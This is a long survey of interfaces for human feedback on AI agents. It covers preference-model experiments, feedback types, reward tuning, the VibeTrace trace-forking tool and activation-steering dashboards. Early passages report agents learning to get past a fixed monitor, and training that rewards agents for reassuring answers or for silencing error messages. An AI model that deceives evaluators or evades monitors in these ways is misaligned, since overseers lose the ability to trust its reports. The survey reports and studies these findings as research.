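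The same problem can arise with features. If an evaluator always believes that grasping and lifting happen together, designers can learn only the combined value of the two from their judgements. Lang and Forré show that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to cover all the combinations of features that can occur. Designers could therefore look for pairs of features that evaluators always believe occur together, and add clips that clearly show one without the other.

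### Letting evaluators ask for evidence

Lang and colleagues suggest letting evaluators question the agent about anything that affects the reward. An evaluator who can't tell whether the agent switched off error messages could then ask. A true answer would distinguish success with error messages on from success with them off, which produce the same log.

But if the answer comes from the agent, it becomes part of the display, and training can reward a reassuring answer just as it rewarded a silent log. Lang and colleagues link this to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer. They describe this problem as unsolved.

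Evidence from a source other than the agent, such as an automatic record of its commands, avoids this problem, but it must still be relevant to what the evaluator is judging. The students in Wen and colleagues' study could test the programs however they liked, but they mostly wrote simple tests, the kind that training had rewarded the model for passing.

Software can ask some of the questions, but it may have to adapt as the agent changes. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that small language model agents often learned to get past a fixed monitor. The agents deceived much less when the monitor kept training alongside them and had to cite evidence from the full record.

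## Displayed numbers and cues that change people's answers

A display can also add information that isn't part of the behaviour, such as a score next to a clip, a progress bar or the wording of a question. The green check marks, for example, may have given reviewers of agents' traces false confidence. Such additions can change which clip an evaluator prefers, even if the clips stay the same.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used this effect on purpose. RLHF algorithms rely on a preference model, a formula for how people turn their goals into choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit the formula, whereas other researchers have looked for formulas that fit people better.

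### Two ways to score a path

Most of their experiments used a game in which a delivery van drives around a grid. An ordinary move subtracts 1 point, a coin adds 1, and reaching the destination adds 50. Hitting a sheep subtracts 50 and ends the game. Participants compared pairs of short paths, usually three moves long.

*Partial return* is the reward collected within a clip. The usual logistic formula assumes that people compare clips this way. *Regret* measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. In a game without chance, the regret of a clip σ is:

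$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{end})\Big)$$

V*(s) is the reward the van would collect from state s onward if it drove perfectly. The clip starts in state s_0 and ends in s_end, and its partial return is the sum of its rewards r_t.

Suppose the van starts five moves from the destination. Path A goes three moves straight towards it. Path B goes three moves in the opposite direction and picks up a coin on the last square.

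| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 | −3 + 1 = −2 |
| Moves left to the destination | 2 | 8 |
| Most reward still available | 50 − 2 = 48 | 50 − 8 = 42 |
| Best possible total | 45 | 40 |
| Regret | 45 − 45 = 0 | 45 − 40 = 5 |

Partial return favours path B by 1 point, while regret favours path A by 5. With β = 1, an evaluator who follows partial return picks A about 27% of the time, and one who follows regret more than 99% of the time. If people judge by regret but the algorithm assumes partial return, it will wrongly infer that the three moves in path A were rewarding in themselves.

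### Showing a number, teaching a rule, changing the question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught all participants the value of everything in the game. The team could then calculate both quantities for each path and check how many choices matched each one. They tried three interventions:

- *Showing the quantity.* One group saw each path's partial return, labelled as its score. Another saw its regret, labelled "opportunity cost", and a control group saw neither. The team asked everyone which path showed better behaviour and didn't tell anyone to use the numbers.
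- *Teaching the preference model.* Participants learned to calculate one of the quantities, practised choosing paths by it with feedback, and then judged 50 new pairs.
- *Changing the question.* The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage partial return, the team asked which path had "better immediate outcomes". To encourage regret, they asked which path "reflects better decision-making".

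The table shows how many choices matched the quantity that the team wanted people to use.

| Intervention | Target | People (intervention / control) | Match in control group | Match with intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the quantity | Partial return | 39 / 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Showing the quantity | Regret | 43 / 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Teaching | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
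| Teaching | Regret | 10 / 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Teaching, then judging a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Teaching, then judging a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| Changing the question | Regret | 9 / 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |

All the increases in the table are statistically significant, and the two small decreases are not. Even without any help, every control group made more choices that matched regret than choices that matched partial return.

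The first two rows are the best evidence that a display can change judgements, because people followed the numbers without being told to. The teaching results are harder to interpret. The team also changed the question after the lessons, asking, for example, which path had the highest "score so far", so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of teaching from that of wording. The team replaced participants who failed checks of attention or understanding. These were 9 of 19 people in the control group and 9 of 19 in the partial return group, but only 1 of 11 in the regret group, so the remaining participants may not have been comparable.

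When people learned a rule in the van game and then judged paths in a spaceship game, only the partial return rule carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out. The regret group reported more difficulty focusing, but its average rating was only 2.4 out of 7, compared with 1.2 in the partial return group. The high match in the control group also left less room for improvement.

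Changing the question can have unintended effects. In a version of the game where tunnels moved the van to a random place, the team asked some participants which path they would "prefer to start with". The team wanted them to consider where the van ended up, which could depend on luck, as well as the reward it collected on the way. Instead, the question shifted answers significantly towards regret, which ignores luck, according to a test based on the logistic formula.

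### Which interventions work without the true reward

Showing people the exact quantity requires the true reward function, which RLHF is supposed to find, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues present this method only as a proof of concept. Changing the question doesn't require the true reward function. Teaching people requires it only for the practice task, so they could practise on a game with known rewards and then judge a task whose rewards are unknown.

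*Training People to Reward Robots* (2025) describes a similar kind of practice. Trainees use a slider to set a reward for a robot's movement, and a blue bar shows them the ideal reward for comparison. They learn how the reward should change with the robot's distance from its target and with the direction and size of its movement.

Answers that matched the assumed model more closely usually led to better learned rewards. In eight of ten comparisons with a control group, algorithms trained on the influenced answers produced near-optimal driving more often. The clearest exception was teaching partial return in the van game, even though it had made people's answers match the model much more closely.

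Comparisons between paths of equal length can't show whether every move is worth a little more or less. If the algorithm adds 2 points to every move, each three-move path gains 6 points and all the comparisons come out the same. But an ordinary move now earns 1 point instead of losing 1, so the van can earn more by driving around forever than by reaching its destination.

Pairs in which one path ends early can expose this mistake. Adding 50 pairs in which one path reached the destination early, with answers calculated from the true reward, led the learned rewards to produce near-optimal driving more often. Training evaluators therefore can't make up for a poor choice of clips.

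### Does the algorithm still learn what people want?

Making people follow the assumed model gives cleaner data, but it may replace the preference developers wanted to learn. Someone trained to follow partial return has to choose path B in the example above, even if they think driving away from the destination is plainly worse.

Participants' own ratings give this objection some support. After the teaching experiment, the team asked how often people agreed with the rule they had learned, on a scale from 1 ("always disagreed") to 7 ("always agreed"). The average was 6.3 for regret but only 4.2 for partial return, which suggests that people in the partial return group had followed a rule they only partly agreed with.

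Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they try to change only how people express their values, not the values themselves. In their lottery example, the same person can think that winning is better than losing, judging by partial return, and that buying a ticket is a mistake, judging by regret. An algorithm can learn from either answer if it correctly models how the person reached it. Likewise, someone who picks path B for its higher score so far may still want the van to reach its destination.

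The answers that best fitted each preference model generally came from the group that the team had steered towards that model. The team also considered whether the interventions had simply taught people more about the game's rewards, but then one group's answers should have fitted both models best.

But these experiments can't show that people's values stay the same, because the team told participants what everything was worth. Chatbot evaluators aren't told this. Ghafouri and colleagues cite research in which people choose option A over B but then give B a higher rating. People also respond differently to a "90% survival rate" than to a "10% mortality rate". If someone has no settled preference, a displayed number or a leading question may help create one.

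Checking answers for consistency wouldn't show whether they measure what the designers intended. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", and whose answers may be very consistent but measure something else. Trained evaluators could likewise apply a rule consistently whether or not it captures what they want. A shared definition can still help when annotators disagree only because they understand a word differently.

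The reply by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues is therefore most convincing when people agree on the goal and only need to know how to score a clip. It is weaker for judgements about harm or politics, where the wording may affect the goal itself.

Kompatscher and colleagues, by contrast, left predicted rewards off their radial chart. Suppose a reward model wrongly gives a falling robot a score of 8 and a hopping robot a score of 5. If users see these scores and defer to them, the reward model will be trained on its own mistake. The numbers in the van game carried no such risk because they came from the true reward.

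In most real uses of RLHF, predictions are the only scores available, so there is good reason to hide them. The chart's suggested comparisons are less of a problem because they affect which behaviours people compare without indicating which is better.

### What people believe about the agent

Regret assumes that the agent will act perfectly after the clip ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, argue that people's answers depend on how capable they think the agent is. In their example, a car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a car that learns to prefer it and drives imperfectly may go over the edge.

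Suppose a risky action leads to a choice between winning 10 points and losing 10, while a safe action leads to 0. If the agent makes the right choice with probability p, the risky action is worth:

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

An evaluator who thinks the agent chooses correctly 90% of the time values the risky action at 8 and prefers it. If the agent chooses correctly only 40% of the time, the action is actually worth −2.

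Dandekar and colleagues significantly changed study participants' preferences by priming them with different beliefs about the agent's abilities. A success rate displayed next to a clip could plausibly have a similar effect. This influence might be useful if the information is accurate. In simulations, assuming the agent was perfect often led to worse results than holding a more realistic belief about what it could achieve after training.

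Evaluators also form beliefs about agents just by watching them. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed people videos of agents at different stages of learning. Nine people described their thoughts in interviews, and 34 others answered questions online about a cleaning robot and a robot arm that pushed medication across a table. The comments fell into four themes: the agent's goals, its knowledge, how it made decisions and how it learned.

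The online participants' ratings of progress broadly followed the robots' real progress, but their explanations were less reliable. One observer thought an agent was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward didn't include safety. Another thought the cleaning robot had divided the room into quadrants. Observers mentioned actual machine learning mechanisms in only eight cases.

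The presentation may have encouraged some of these ideas. In the interviews, the agent looked like an elf, and the researchers asked what was going on in its "brain". In the online study, they used a plain robot icon but still asked what goals and knowledge the robot had, which implies that it had some. Interviewees who saw the footage in six short clips also made about three times as many comments as those who saw two long videos.

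Hilpert and colleagues didn't ask participants to train the agents, so they couldn't measure how these beliefs affect feedback. For example, a trainer might punish a robot for a collision if they think it has already learned the room's layout, but not if they think it is exploring.

### Uncertainty and performance bars

*Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) tested whether extra information would make people better trainers. In TAMER, a person watches an agent and presses one key to reward an action or a different key to punish it. The agent learns to predict this feedback and picks the action with the highest predicted reward.

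The 51 trainers taught agents to play Tetris and could train as much as they liked for a week. Some used the ordinary interface, while others also saw a bar chart of either the agent's uncertainty about its moves or the number of lines it had cleared in each game. The increases in the table are relative to the ordinary interface.

| Interface | Trainers | Increase in training time | Increase in feedback | Lines cleared per game after training |
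|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16 | – | – | 927 |
| Uncertainty bars | 19 | 128% | 390% | 645 |
| Performance bars | 16 | 220% | 165% | 1,242 |

People who saw uncertainty bars gave the most feedback, but their agents played worst. The way the software calculated uncertainty suggests a reason. It measured how much the current state of the board differed from the three most similar states that had already received feedback:

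$$U = 0.55\,d_1 + 0.3\,d_2 + 0.15\,d_3$$

The distances d are ordered from the nearest of these states to the farthest. If they are 2, 4 and 6, the uncertainty is 1.1 + 1.2 + 0.9 = 3.2. Once the trainer gives feedback on the current state, the nearest distance becomes 0 and the next two are 2 and 4, so the uncertainty falls to 1.2. It falls by the same amount whichever key the trainer presses, so even wrong feedback shortens the bar.

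Li and colleagues explain the results with the saying "you get what you measure". Later in training, people who saw uncertainty bars gave feedback on a wider range of boards, including many with blocks piled up in the middle. Feedback on those boards probably taught the agent little. People who gave more focused feedback trained better agents.

This explanation is plausible, but the differences in lines cleared were not statistically significant (p = 0.24 for uncertainty and 0.27 for performance). The evidence that the bars increased feedback is stronger, though the team used one-sided tests. A two-sided test would double the p-value for the performance bars from 0.034 to 0.068, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

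Comparisons with other people can also motivate trainers. *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward*, by Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, cites earlier research in which showing trainers how well their agent performed compared with other people's greatly affected their engagement.

Software can measure performance in Tetris by counting cleared lines. In most RLHF tasks it would have to use the reward model's predictions instead, and a rising bar could then reward trainers for reinforcing that model's mistakes. Uncertainty is easier to display because it doesn't require a true score, but in this study the uncertainty bars were the ones that seemed to distract people from the task.

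## Displays through which users steer a system

An evaluator who picks one of two clips adds a single label to a training set. The label's effect appears only after another round of training, mixed with the effects of many other labels. Other displays let people steer a system more directly, by giving richer feedback, adjusting the reward function, redirecting an agent mid-run, or changing the numbers inside a language model while it writes.

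### Five ways to give training feedback

*RLHF-Blender* offers five types of feedback in one interface, and researchers can switch each type on or off for an experiment.

| Type | What the user does | How the software can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scores an episode with a slider | The reward model learns to predict the score |
| Comparison | Drags episodes into order | The order becomes scores for the reward model to predict |
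| Correction | Gives a better action, or drags the agent to a better position | The corrected version wins a comparison with the original |
| Demonstration | Performs the task | The policy imitates it, or it gets the highest possible reward |
| Description | Highlights important features or builds a desired end state | The reward model predicts more reward when those features are present |

If a robot puts a cup down at the edge of a table, a rating of 4 out of 10 doesn't reveal what was wrong. A comparison with a clip where the cup stands in the middle gives a hint, but the clips may differ in other ways too. If the user moves the cup 20 centimetres inwards, that correction identifies the problem. The description "cups should stand away from the edge" also covers tables the robot hasn't seen.

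Richer types of feedback are harder for an interface to support and for users to give. Demonstrations usually need controls built for the task, and people may be unable to demonstrate some tasks, such as moving every joint of a walking robot.

### What makes feedback good

In their 2024 framework, Metz and colleagues reviewed 141 papers and condensed the criteria they found into seven qualities.

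| Quality | Meaning | One way to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | Users can convey what they intend | Ask how satisfied they are, or see which type they choose |
| Ease | Feedback takes little time and effort | Time the responses or survey mental load |
| Definiteness | The software captures the feedback and the user's uncertainty | Check which of these it records |
| Context independence | Answers depend little on the user, the interface or earlier answers | Vary the interface and compare answers |
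| Precision | Repeated judgements agree | Ask about the same behaviour again |
| Unbiasedness | Errors don't lean in one direction | Compare answers with known correct labels |
| Informativeness | The reward model learns something new | Measure how much its uncertainty falls |

Consistency and expressiveness can conflict. Metz and colleagues expect comparisons to be the most consistent type of feedback, because the user chooses between a few visible options. Someone giving a demonstration chooses from a vast number of possible action sequences and might choose differently another day. But Metz and colleagues also expect users to find corrections, demonstrations and descriptions more expressive, especially when the agent is still unskilled. Both predictions are drawn from the literature and are not tested in the framework.

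### Learning from several types at once

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared the types in ten simulated environments, including walking robots and highway driving, and added a sixth, in which the user compares two descriptions. Software generated all the feedback, 10,000 items of each type, from the true reward or from expert agents.

Other types of feedback matched or beat comparisons, the standard choice in RLHF, across the environments. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations did best for a swimming robot. In three environments, some types of feedback produced agents as good as the experts. In others, such as the four-legged "ant", every type produced agents that performed well below those trained on the true reward.

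When the team added errors, descriptions also lost the least agreement with the true reward, while ratings and comparisons lost more. But this agreement poorly predicted how well an agent would perform. A simulated humanoid trained with demonstrations came close to expert performance even though its learned reward correlated only weakly with the true one.

The simulated descriptions were unusually good, however, because software sorted the agents' states and actions into 10,000 clusters and labelled each cluster with its average true reward. A person would have to work out what the members of a cluster had in common and then estimate their average reward. The experiment also used the same number of items for each type of feedback, although 10,000 demonstrations would take a person far longer to give than 10,000 comparisons. The results therefore show how much an algorithm can learn from each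 type when someone supplies it well, but not what an interface should offer to real users.

The scale of a rating can matter too. To learn from ratings, Metz and colleagues trained the reward model so that its rewards for the steps of a clip add up to the clip's rating:

$$L = \Big(v - \sum_t \hat{r}_t\Big)^2$$

Here v is the rating and r̂_t is the predicted reward at step t. If the predictions for three steps are 2, 1 and 2, they add up to 5, so a rating of 8 gives an error of (8 − 5)² = 9. Because ratings run from 1 to 10, even the worst clip should have a positive total, so an agent could earn more by never finishing its task, as in the van game.

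The team averaged the predictions of six reward models, one per type, with mixed results. The combination matched the best single type for a cheetah-like robot, but for a two-legged walker it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse. Giving less weight to uncertain models didn't solve this. Early tests suggested that a few well-chosen types work better than all six.

Users can also judge whole policies by their features. In *Aligning Agent Policies with Preferences*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe each policy by a list of features, such as how easily people can intervene in it. Their software learns which features a user prefers and generates new policies to match. It leaves out policies that are worse than others on every feature, because the user's choice would be obvious and reveal little about their preferences. The team tested this only with synthetic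 preferences.

### Tuning the reward function on a map

Sometimes designers know what should count towards the reward but not how much each part should count. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Reward Tuning*, built an interface for this problem. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum:

$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + w_3 r_3 + w_4 r_4$$

In the main example, a two-legged robot has to do the splits. The four terms measure the angle between its thighs, how close it is to the ground, how straight its legs are and how straight its torso is.

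Badly chosen weights on these terms can give the wrong behaviour the highest score. Suppose an attempt at the splits scores 2.5, 0.9, −0.3 and −0.2 on the four terms, while standing upright scores 0 on all of them. With weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.4, the splits total 0.25 + 0.09 − 0.27 − 0.08 = −0.01, so the robot scores higher by standing still. The weights the example user finally chose, 0.2, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, raise the total for the splits to 0.73.

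The user doesn't have to guess these weights. The software first trains a policy that takes the weights as an input, so that it can quickly produce behaviour for many different combinations. The user then works like this:

1. A scatter plot shows each sampled behaviour as a dot. The software measures similarity by dynamic time warping and draws the map with t-SNE.
2. The user drags the mouse over a group of dots. A second chart, with one vertical axis per weight, shows which weights produced those behaviours.
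3. The interface plays sample videos from the group and plots measurements such as joint angles over time. A narrow band on these plots means that the behaviours are alike, so a few videos represent the group well.
4. The user filters out bad behaviours or moves to a more promising group, which narrows the range of weights.
5. Once the weights are settled, the software trains the policy further with them.

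In the example, the first cluster contains robots that keep their bodies straight and fall over. The likely cause, visible in the weight chart, is too much weight on straightness. The second cluster contains real attempts at the splits, but some robots tip over at the end. Their torso height then drops close to zero, so the user can filter out all such runs at once instead of watching each video.

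Shi and colleagues' evaluation was much simpler than the interface and involved no robots, videos or people. They scattered 200 random points on a plane and made one of them the target. A simulated user repeatedly chose the better of two clusters until one point remained. The score was 1 minus the normalised distance between that point and the target.

After 15 queries on average, the score was 0.954 with one model of user error and 0.972 with another, compared with 0.929 and 0.904 for pairwise comparison. The remaining distance to the target was about 35% smaller than with pairwise comparison in the first case and 71% smaller in the second. Ranking and clustering methods did only slightly better than pairwise comparison.

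The test favoured the map in two ways. It assumed that positions on the map perfectly reflect how similar behaviours are, which t-SNE doesn't guarantee. It also counted a judgement between two clusters as one query, although a person would have to watch several videos to estimate the average quality of each. Shi and colleagues add that users need some skill in reading charts, and that teaching them this could take longer than ordinary pairwise comparison.

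The method also works only if the reward already includes the right terms. Without a term for the angle between the thighs, users could not target that angle directly by changing the weights. With the radial chart by Kompatscher and colleagues, users still select groups, but the system learns the reward without such terms.

### Redirecting a coding agent in the middle of a run

Users usually steer language model agents in a simpler way, by typing another message. If an agent made a mistake 20 steps ago, the user can either ask it to repair the damage or start again and lose the good steps too. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who found both options too coarse.

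The team's answer is VibeTrace, an addition to the open-source coding agent OpenCode. Magentic-UI also lets users step in during a run, but VibeTrace lets them return to an earlier step. It records a run as a series of events:

$$\tau = \{e_1, \dots, e_n\}, \qquad e_i = (a_i, s_i, o_i, t_i, r_i)$$

Each VibeTrace event records the agent's action, the state in which the agent took it, the output, the time and the resulting state. If the agent runs a test, the action is the command and the output might be "2 tests failed". The 12 types of action include calling the language model, reading, searching, writing, running a command, asking the user a question and handing work to another agent.

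The interface opens a tab for each request and divides the work into cards, one for each subtask or helper agent. A card shows the actions as a flowchart:

- An icon marks the type of action.
- A node's size represents how long the action took, and its opacity represents how many tokens it used.
- Red marks a failed action.
- Arrows connect each action to those that follow from it.

The card also lists the total time, tokens, cost and number of model calls. Users can filter for expensive steps, point at a node to see its details, or click it to find the matching place in the conversation.

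These markings highlight steps that were slow or costly, or that ended in an error message. If an agent guesses a ticket price, the step is quick and cheap and returns no error, so its node doesn't stand out.

In one case from the study, an agent researched two ways of building an interface but didn't deliver the web page that the user wanted. The flowchart showed three red nodes. The first marked a temporary limit on web searches, which did no lasting harm. The other two were red because the agent lacked the tool for writing files. The red nodes showed the user where to look, but he relied on a written summary at the last node to learn how those two were connected.

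To redirect a run, the user "forks" it by picking any earlier node and typing an instruction there. The agent keeps everything before that node and continues on a new branch, while the old branch stays on the chart in grey. One participant had an agent build an app that suggests meals. He liked the planned features but not the colours, which the agent had chosen without asking him. He forked the run just before the agent began building and told it to settle the design first. The agent then asked him several questions about style and built a version he preferred.

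Users can also attach comments to parts of a trace or give feedback on the final result. VibeTrace can learn from both, but neither changes the current run.

### Turning corrections into skills

A correction normally helps only once, and the user has to repeat it in the next project. VibeTrace tries to turn corrections into skills, which are written instructions that the agent loads when a task seems to call for them. The language model itself stays the same. After each task, the process has three stages:

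1. A language model reads the trace and the feedback, and estimates whether the lesson is reusable, specific and safe.
2. If so, a language model writes down when the lesson applies, what should change and how the agent should proceed. It can create a new skill, revise or merge existing ones, or remove one.
3. A language model scores each proposed change, and VibeTrace applies the best ones.

After the meal app project, VibeTrace created a skill with an instruction to confirm the visual style before building a web page. In a later project, the agent loaded this skill and asked about the style without a reminder.

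The scoring in the last stage has a side effect. A change must first reach a minimum for reusability and correctness. Its score then depends on three predicted savings, in tokens, time and tool calls:

$$\text{Score} = \sqrt[3]{\max(0,\rho_{\text{tokens}})\cdot\max(0,\rho_{\text{time}})\cdot\max(0,\rho_{\text{calls}})}$$

If the predicted savings are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.3, the score is the cube root of 0.006, or about 0.18, which is above the minimum of 0.10 used in the team's experiments. But if any of the savings is zero or negative, the score is zero. Suppose a user teaches the agent to run every test before it declares a task finished. This makes runs longer, so VibeTrace discards the lesson, however useful, unless the model predicts that it will save work elsewhere. A user who corrects an agent for carelessness may therefore find that the correction doesn't last.

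### What the VibeTrace studies measured

Twenty people with experience of coding agents answered ten multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done in a real trace, where an error was or what had caused it. Each person saw five traces in VibeTrace's format and five as OpenCode's ordinary text output. They answered 95% of questions correctly with VibeTrace and 76% with the text, and took an average of 44 seconds with VibeTrace and 100 seconds with the text. Both differences were statistically significant.

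This is strong evidence that the chart helps people find things in a trace, although, as with AgentGUI, the questions specified what to look for. Participants only read traces, so the study didn't test whether they would fork at the right place or whether forking leads to better work.

Eight expert users tried the whole system on two tasks and then in their own projects. They gave it an average of 85.9 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, and six of them spent most of their time in the trace panel. This test had no comparison group.

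Yan and colleagues tested the skills on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with automatic tests. The agent built skills on 30 tasks and then attempted 20 related ones, five times each. The table shows averages and standard deviations across the five runs.

| Measure | No skills | Skills from traces only | Skills from traces and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | 65.0% ± 3.2 | 65.0% ± 4.5 | 68.0% ± 2.4 |
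| Cost per task (cents) | 1.29 ± 0.19 | 1.20 ± 0.17 | 1.09 ± 0.09 |
| Time per task (seconds) | 268 ± 16 | 257 ± 25 | 229 ± 16 |
| Tool calls per task | 38.3 ± 3.9 | 36.4 ± 3.8 | 34.5 ± 2.6 |

With skills, the agent passed 68 in 100 attempts instead of 65. That gain is about the size of the spread between runs, so the experiment doesn't establish that skills make the agent solve more problems. Cost fell by 15.5%, which is also close to the spread between runs without skills. The saving in time is clearer, at more than twice the spread.

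Software gave all of the feedback. When the agent failed a task, the software forked the run with a fixed hint to look for the root cause and make a minimal fix. When the agent succeeded, the software added a sentence of approval. Real users could give better feedback because they can explain what is wrong with a particular solution, but they could also do worse without the benchmark's tests, which the software used to check each solution. The instruction to make a minimal fix may account for some of the savings.

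### Reading a chatbot's picture of its user

A chatbot's answer can depend on what the model infers about the user, even if the user never stated it. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built TalkTuner, a display that shows these inferences next to the chat. It has bars for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each with a confidence percentage.

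The numbers come from the model's activations, the values that its network computes while processing text. For the model they used, LLaMa2Chat-13B, the activations at one layer form a list of 5,120 numbers for each token. To read the user's gender, the software adds the words "I think the gender of this user is" after the conversation and takes the activations at the last word. A probe, which is a simple classifier, turns them into a probability:

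$$p = \sigma(x \cdot \theta)$$

In this formula, x is the list of activations, θ is the list of the probe's learned weights, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The team trained the probes on thousands of conversations in which language models played users with known attributes.

Users can click an arrow to pin an attribute, for example to "male". The software then pushes the activations in a certain direction as the model writes:

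$$x' = x + N v$$

Here v is the direction and N is the strength. For example, if the activations were (1, −1), v were (0.6, 0.8) and the probe used the same direction, it would compute 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, or a probability of 45%. With N = 8, the activations become (5.8, 5.4), the result rises to 7.8 and the probability is above 99.9%.

Chen and colleagues used separate directions for reading and control because the directions that worked best for reading were not the best for control. They therefore had to test the two functions separately.

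### Testing the readout and the control

The reading probes were right 94% to 98% of the time on simulated conversations that were not used to train them. The team then asked 19 people to use TalkTuner for tasks such as planning a trip, and compared the display with what the participants said about themselves. After six turns, the display was right 78% of the time on average for age, gender and education.

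This figure is less impressive given who took part. All 19 participants had at least a college degree, at least 17 were between 18 and 34, and 11 were women. A display that always showed a college-educated adult woman would have been right at least 82% of the time.

To test whether a display reflects what is going on in the model, it would be better to check whether it predicts the chatbot's answers than whether it matches the user's own description. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed that the model had inferred he was female. The dashboard was wrong about him but explained the chatbot's behaviour. Chen and colleagues saw this several times.

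To test control of each attribute, the team wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. The chatbot answered each question under two opposite settings, and GPT-4 judged which answer came from which setting. GPT-4 was right on 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the attribute, compared with 50% for guessing. With the reading directions, it was right on 80% to 93%.

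The test shows that the control has an effect in the intended direction, but it doesn't measure unwanted effects. In one case, a setting meant to adapt the chatbot's advice changed a factual claim. When someone asked about travelling to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights, but with socioeconomic status set to low, it said that there were no direct flights.

Participants found similar effects themselves. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives and got an eight-day one after lowering his status setting. Three noticed more detailed answers when they set their gender to male. Nearly half identified some kind of biased response. Many liked being able to correct the chatbot's assumptions about them, though five found those assumptions uncomfortable to see.

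One changed answer is weak evidence that a control works if the chatbot picks its words partly at random, because two answers can then differ even under the same setting. To tell whether the control caused the difference, a user would have to generate several answers with each setting.

### Sliders for preferences

Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, used the same kind of control for everyday preferences, such as budget or luxury. They compared ordinary prompting with three interfaces:

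- *Select* has a slider from −100 to 100 that users can move at any time.
- *Calibrate* shows pairs of answers before the conversation and sets the strength according to which ones the user prefers.
- *Learn* adjusts the strength by itself when the user complains, for example that a gift is too expensive, and displays the result.

To test control, the team measured whether a stronger setting made the answers more luxurious. They compared each answer with Yelp reviews of expensive and cheap places, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings. An answer's score was its similarity to the expensive reviews minus its similarity to the cheap ones. To test whether the interfaces served their users, the team also correlated these scores with preferences that 14 participants had stated in advance.

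| Interface | Setting and answers | Stated preference and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | – | 0.11 |
| Select | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Calibrate | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Learn | 0.40 | 0.26 |

Calibrate had the best match with people's preferences, yet its setting had no measurable relation to the answers. For example, the calibration set the chatbot to a budget of −75 for one participant who wanted something more luxurious, and they then typed requests for luxury until they got it. The good match may therefore be due as much to what participants typed as to the control.

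Participants didn't feel significantly more in control or satisfied with any of the interfaces than with prompting, but they did expect the chatbot to remember their preferences better. They disagreed about who should set the strength. Six liked Select best, five Learn and three Calibrate. Some who disliked Learn wanted to edit what it had learned about them.

Text quality declined when steering exceeded a certain strength, which differs between models, so the team mapped the slider to the range where quality held up. They also tested whether a written request could still change the answers while steering was on. For the cost preference, a request made a significant difference in only one of five models, which they chose for the study. With the others, users who set the slider wrongly might have struggled to correct the chatbot by talking to it.

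Few tools let users change a model's activations as well as see them. Of the three tools for everyday users that *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) classifies, only TalkTuner does. Another of the three, presented in *Neural Transparency* (2025), predicts a custom chatbot's traits, and the paper leaves steering to future work.

A display can still be useful without a control. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), a randomised study with 246 people, a live display of a chatbot's traits helped users predict and judge its behaviour and made them less overconfident about their predictions. This study comes closer to testing whether a display is useful than TalkTuner's comparison with self-reports, because it measures what people understood about the chatbot.

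### Reach, reversal and visible effects

The controls differ in how much they change, how easily users can undo them and how soon the effect appears.

| What the user changes | Reach | How to undo it | When the effect appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | All later behaviour, including situations nobody judged | Remove the feedback and train again | After training, mixed with other feedback |
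| Reward weights | All later behaviour, but only through terms someone has written | Restore the old weights and, if necessary, train again | At once for sampled behaviours, later for the final policy |
| Run in progress | The rest of one run | Return to the old branch | As the new branch grows next to the old one |
| Internal state | Every answer while the setting is on | Switch it off | In the next answer |

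The controls that affect the most behaviour show their effects most slowly and least clearly. Someone who labels clips, for example, may never learn what effect a particular label had. Solomon and colleagues found that showing the old and new policies side by side helps only if the display includes situations where the two behave differently.

A quick response can also mislead. The user who set a low socioeconomic status would see at once that the answer about Hawaii had changed, but not that it had become false. Undoing a setting also doesn't undo its consequences. A user can take back an agent's decisions by forking, but not an email the agent has already sent.

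Through VibeTrace's skills, a correction made in one run can affect many others. The participant with the meal app wanted different colours in one project, and the agent now asks about style in every similar project. VibeTrace shows where each skill came from and when it applies, so the user can check whether the skill generalises the correction correctly.
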